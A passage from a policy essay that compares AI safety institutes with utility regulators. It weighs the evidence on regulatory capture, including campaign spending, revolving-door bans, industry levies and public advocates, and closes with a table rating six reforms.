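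On the other side, Public First, which Anthropic backs, gave another $3 million to a committee supporting Scott Wiener, a longtime advocate of AI safety. A newer group, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Hashim and Irwin conclude that money can't overcome voters' desire for regulation. They write for Transformer, whose main funder also backs AI safety work, and they published before the election.

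One race does support their conclusion. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing Alex Bores in a New York congressional contest. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. In the invented state, both candidates for governor sided with customers once enough people based their votes on utility prices. When an issue matters to that many voters, donors can change who wins without changing the policy. The spending may still have worked if it frightened candidates elsewhere into keeping quiet about AI.

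### What a job ban would cost

A well-paid job offer could tempt an AI tester as easily as a utility commissioner. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who disagreed about how much the revolving door has mattered in AI so far. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, when most credible experts either had ties to the industry or were likely to join it after leaving government.

The temptation to go easy on a possible future employer is not quite the same in AI as in utilities, because AI developers compete for staff. A tester who finds a serious flaw in one company's model may impress its rivals. Che's argument that regulators are sometimes tough to show their ability therefore seems more plausible for AI than for utilities. The argument fails where every developer wants the same thing, such as easier tests.

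Revolving-door restrictions would probably do more damage in AI than in utility regulation. Law and Long linked some restrictions to shorter service and less expertise among utility commissioners. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) estimates that five to ten American firms produce the most advanced AI. Banning safety institute testers from working for any of them would rule out many of the best-paid jobs that use their skills.

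Paying people during the ban would reduce the cost to them. Suppose that a tester earns $200,000 a year and could earn $700,000 at a developer. A year's ban without other work costs the tester $700,000, or $500,000 if the institute keeps paying the old salary. If ten testers left each year, the bill would be:

10 × $200,000 = $2 million

That is a fifth of the US center's regular budget, but only about 2.5% of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). Recruits would still see the remaining $500,000 as a drawback of the job.

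A narrower rule would bar testers only from joining a developer whose models they had recently tested. To leave testers free to join competitors, the institute would have to assign each of them to only one or two developers, so it would no longer have testers who could compare models across the whole industry.

Wei and colleagues suggest giving regulators better pay and careers, and training government ethics offices in AI, since these offices often know too little about the industry to judge a conflict of interest. Neither measure would drive specialists away.

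### A compulsory levy and a voluntary gift

Missouri's assessment on utilities and OpenAI's contribution to AISI's research grants are both industry money, but only the assessment is mandatory. A company that gives voluntarily can stop after a report it dislikes.

Companies can also provide staff. One expert told Wei and colleagues that some government posts have no funding or need outside money, and that companies can help pay for them. Another thought that technical staff made congressional offices less likely to propose the most extreme regulation. That may be because the staff know what would work, or because they see the problem as the industry does. A levy could pay for the same expertise without letting a company decide which posts to fund.

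The levy could be small. If five developers each had $20 billion in yearly revenue, a charge of 0.1% would raise:

5 × $20 billion × 0.1% = $100 million

This is ten times the US center's regular budget and about a third of the rate that Missouri's electric utilities pay. Small developers could be exempt without reducing the total much.

The effect of a utility commission's funding source is untested, so the case for a levy rests mostly on reasoning. A levy would also leave the institute dependent on developers for access to their models, which is the more serious dependence. A developer could still punish a harsh report by withholding its next model, unless the law gave the institute a right to test it.

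Auditors in the Gujarat experiment reported more honestly once plants no longer chose and paid them. This finding is more directly relevant to private evaluators such as METR, because developers still decide whether to give them access. The problem is harder in AI because a second team testing a model may miss the same dangerous ability as the first, whereas researchers in Gujarat could check an auditor's figures by measuring the pollution again.

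### Creating something to intervene in

Consumer advocates influence utility prices by putting evidence before a commission that has to respond to it. An AI test has no such proceeding. The developer supplies a model, the institute tests it, and the two discuss the results in private. Money for a charity to take part would be wasted, because there is nothing to take part in. A government would first have to create:

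- a decision with legal consequences, such as whether a developer's safeguards meet a required standard;
- a record of the developer's claims and the institute's results;
- a right for outsiders to read that record and question the developer;
- a duty to answer serious objections, which a court could enforce.

A hearing on every model would be too slow. Minnesota and Michigan normally allow ten months for a rate case, while Anthropic released two models within about three weeks in September 2026. A yearly hearing on each developer's general safety plan would be more realistic. Some of the record would have to stay secret because it could help attackers, and vetting the staff of one public advocate would be easier than vetting the staff of a dozen charities. A public office therefore looks more suitable for AI than California's payments to private groups.

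For now, outsiders can send written comments when a federal agency proposes a rule or asks for information. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 comments on 40 such requests about AI. In this sample, comments from universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as business comments of the same length, and businesses mostly cited websites. This contrasts with earlier research, which had warned that well-resourced groups could gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical information.

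Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone give industry an advantage in information. This is good evidence that outsiders have something to contribute, but it doesn't show whose comments the agencies acted on. Counting citations also misses the information the government most needs from developers, because a company can describe its own unpublished tests without citing anything.

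Public comments may not change much either, even when agencies acknowledge them. In Love's research on 854 federal rules, cited by Tran and colleagues, when agencies referred to a public comment, they left the binding text unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

### Why the utility methods don't fit

Every utility commission sets prices, so economists can compare one commission's decisions with another's. AI safety institutes have no such common measure. The number of flaws an institute finds in a model depends on how hard it looked as well as on how flawed the model is.

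The comparison of bank supervisors suggests a substitute. Two institutes could test the same model separately and exchange results only after both had finished. If one regularly found fewer problems, someone could investigate why. The United States and Britain have already tested models together, so this would be a modest change.

There are also too few institutes for statistics to be of much use. Suppose that two of four institutes have a duty to publish their results, and that those two turn out to be the most thorough. Four institutes can be split into pairs in six ways, so the chance of that result by luck alone is one in six, or 17%. With six institutes, three of which publish, even a perfect result would only just reach the usual 5% standard:

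1 ÷ 20 = 5%

New institutes will help only slowly. Germany is planning one, but LawAI reports that it would not be a new regulatory authority and that its exact scope is undecided.

Most institutes also have little power. A utility gains millions from a favorable order, but an AI company gains much less from influencing a body that can't give orders. It has more reason to influence the legislators who decide whether the institute will ever be able to give them. The best place to look for capture in AI may therefore be lawmaking, as it was in the early history of state commissions.

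The remaining difference is competition. A household can't change its electricity network, but most people can switch to another chatbot. This limits what developers can charge, but it doesn't protect people from cyberattacks carried out with a model that somebody else bought.

### Weak rules and rules that burden rivals

Stigler thought that industries wanted protection from new competitors most of all. Metcalf expresses a similar fear in *AI safety and regulatory capture* (2025), arguing that AI safety rules have enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organizations use the rules to enrich themselves unjustly.

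The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, explains how this could happen even if safety advocates act in good faith. It borrows Bruce Yandle's story of bootleggers and Baptists, who both support a ban on selling alcohol. The Baptists support it for moral reasons, and the bootleggers support it because it brings them customers. In AI, sincere campaigners would make the moral case for costly rules, and large developers would support the rules because smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

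A $5 million testing program costs 0.025% of annual revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue, but 5% for a company with $100 million.

The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed mostly feared weak rules, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One thought the idea irrelevant because the cost of training a model, which could reach a billion dollars, would alone keep small firms out. The R Street Institute considers the market more open than this, citing research that found five or six companies taking turns in the lead and about ten more close behind. Rules that had little effect on the leaders could still hurt those ten.

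A size threshold protects small developers, but companies can lobby over where it is set. Interviewees described attempts to raise the threshold in the EU's AI Act so that fewer models would count as advanced. If legislators set a threshold too high, it can exempt large firms along with small ones.

The evidence so far better supports the worry about weak rules. Leading the Future has campaigned against regulation, and the experts shared that worry. Anthropic has supported candidates who favor safety rules, but it may do so because it believes in the rules, because it expects them to cost its rivals more, or both.

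### Interviews and news reports about industry influence

The interviews by Wei and colleagues also covered how companies exert influence. Agenda-setting, or shaping what policymakers see as the problem, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academics in 10, and control of information in 9. Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as important. A company can set the agenda by telling legislators that regulation would mean losing a race with China, or by concentrating on one kind of harm so that others get less attention.

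The counts reflect which methods informed observers noticed, not how much each method changed policy. Interviewees saw a list of methods before saying which mattered, and none of them worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The interviews took place in early 2024, before Leading the Future existed, so donations would probably rank higher today. Most interviewees didn't think American AI policy had been captured.

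These results are still a reason not to rely too much on the utility research. It has concentrated on things that leave records, such as donations and jobs, rather than things that don't, such as an idea that a legislator picks up at a company's workshop.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger number, 249 instances of what it calls capture mechanisms in 100 news articles. The team drew up a list of 27 mechanisms, and two people marked any they found in each article. Twenty-five of the articles came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around major AI summits and the negotiations over the AI Act.

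The number does not measure how much capture occurs, and Birhane and colleagues say they did not set out to measure that. Their list includes lobbying, sponsoring events, exaggerating what a technology can do and ignoring existing laws. A company can do all of these without changing any regulator's decision, and breaking a law may even show that the company failed to get the law it wanted.

The labels also depended heavily on the reader. Before discussing their differences, the two readers had chosen exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35. The choice of articles mattered too, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had shared but only 3% of the Reuters stories. The list is useful as a guide to what to investigate, but we can infer very little from the total of 249 about how captured AI policy is.

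### Testing as an argument against legislation

An honest institute could serve the industry's interests without being captured. Yew and Judge (2025) point out in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies call AI testing rigorous enough to support their voluntary safety commitments but too new for detailed laws. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the newness of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". More research then makes the voluntary system look more credible, while companies can always say the science is still too new for legislation.

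On this account, a government institute may end up reassuring the public about a system the companies control. Yew and Judge don't claim the tests are useless or that the companies are necessarily insincere. Both of the companies' claims could be true, since a test can be good enough to find some dangers and still too unreliable to write into law.

In Britain, AISI's testing does not seem to have replaced the demand for legislation, since MPs praised its work and complained that it lacked legal powers. But Britain still has no such law three years after AISI opened, so the institute may have helped ministers to delay one. To establish that it did, researchers would have to show that ministers used AISI's existence as a reason not to legislate, and that companies encouraged them to.

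### Is "capture" just a word for bad policy?

Writers on AI use the term "capture" to support very different conclusions. Birhane and colleagues want the public to resist corporate influence over regulation, and *AI Policy for Whom?* (Ericson, Carli and colleagues, 2025) uses "capitalistic capture" to argue for an openly anti-capitalist AI policy. The R Street Institute uses the risk of capture to argue for private governance. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) uses the same risk to argue that lawmakers should seldom write new laws for AI and should rely mostly on general laws on injury, contracts and fraud.

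Writers may often use "capture" to mean little more than a policy they dislike. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. If experts can't agree on what serves the public, almost any decision will look captured to someone. Wei and colleagues also doubt the sincerity of some companies that accuse others of capture.

The word "capture" is still useful for a narrower claim about one decision, if the claim meets Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a definition of the public interest. The public interest will be easier to define in the EU, where the AI Act sets out developers' duties, than in Britain or the United States, where no statute defines the institute's job.

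Even proof of capture would not settle what to do next. Dickinson prefers consumer-protection law, which attorneys general have already used to sue OpenAI, but it does little about a danger that hasn't yet harmed anyone. The R Street Institute recommends private bodies like credit-rating agencies, which it expects to lose business if their judgments are unreliable. Yew and Judge cite the same agencies as a warning, because banks paid for the ratings of their own bonds, which gave the agencies a strong incentive to be generous. The results from Gujarat support that warning wherever the rated company picks the rater.

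### The evidence for six reforms

The ratings below describe how well the evidence supports each reform, not how sensible the reform sounds. None of the evidence comes from an AI institute.

| Reform | Evidence | Strength | What AI would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms for an institute's head | Leaver found more price reviews under commissioners with longer terms, but experience could explain this. The study didn't test protection from dismissal. | Weak | A statute that limits the grounds for removal |
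| Compulsory levy on large developers | No utility study isolates the source of funding. In Gujarat, a common fund worked together with random assignment. | Untested alone; strong in combination | A separate right to test models |
| Paid cooling-off periods | Law and Long linked unpaid restrictions to shorter service and less expertise. They didn't study paid ones. | Untested | Enough money to pay people who have left |
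| Public advocate | Fremeth and colleagues found lower allowed returns where states had an advocate. Before San Bruno, parties to PG&E's rate cases did not check its pipeline safety programs. | Moderate for prices; untested for safety | A hearing, a record and a duty to respond |
| Public log of contacts | PG&E's emails show what unreported contacts can hide. One expert told Wei and colleagues that disclosing lobbyists' meetings would help only slightly. | Weak | Coverage of ministers and White House staff as well as testers |
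| Duty to publish test results | Utility commissions all publish their orders, so there is no group without the duty to compare them with. | Untested | A way to delay or remove details that would help attackers |
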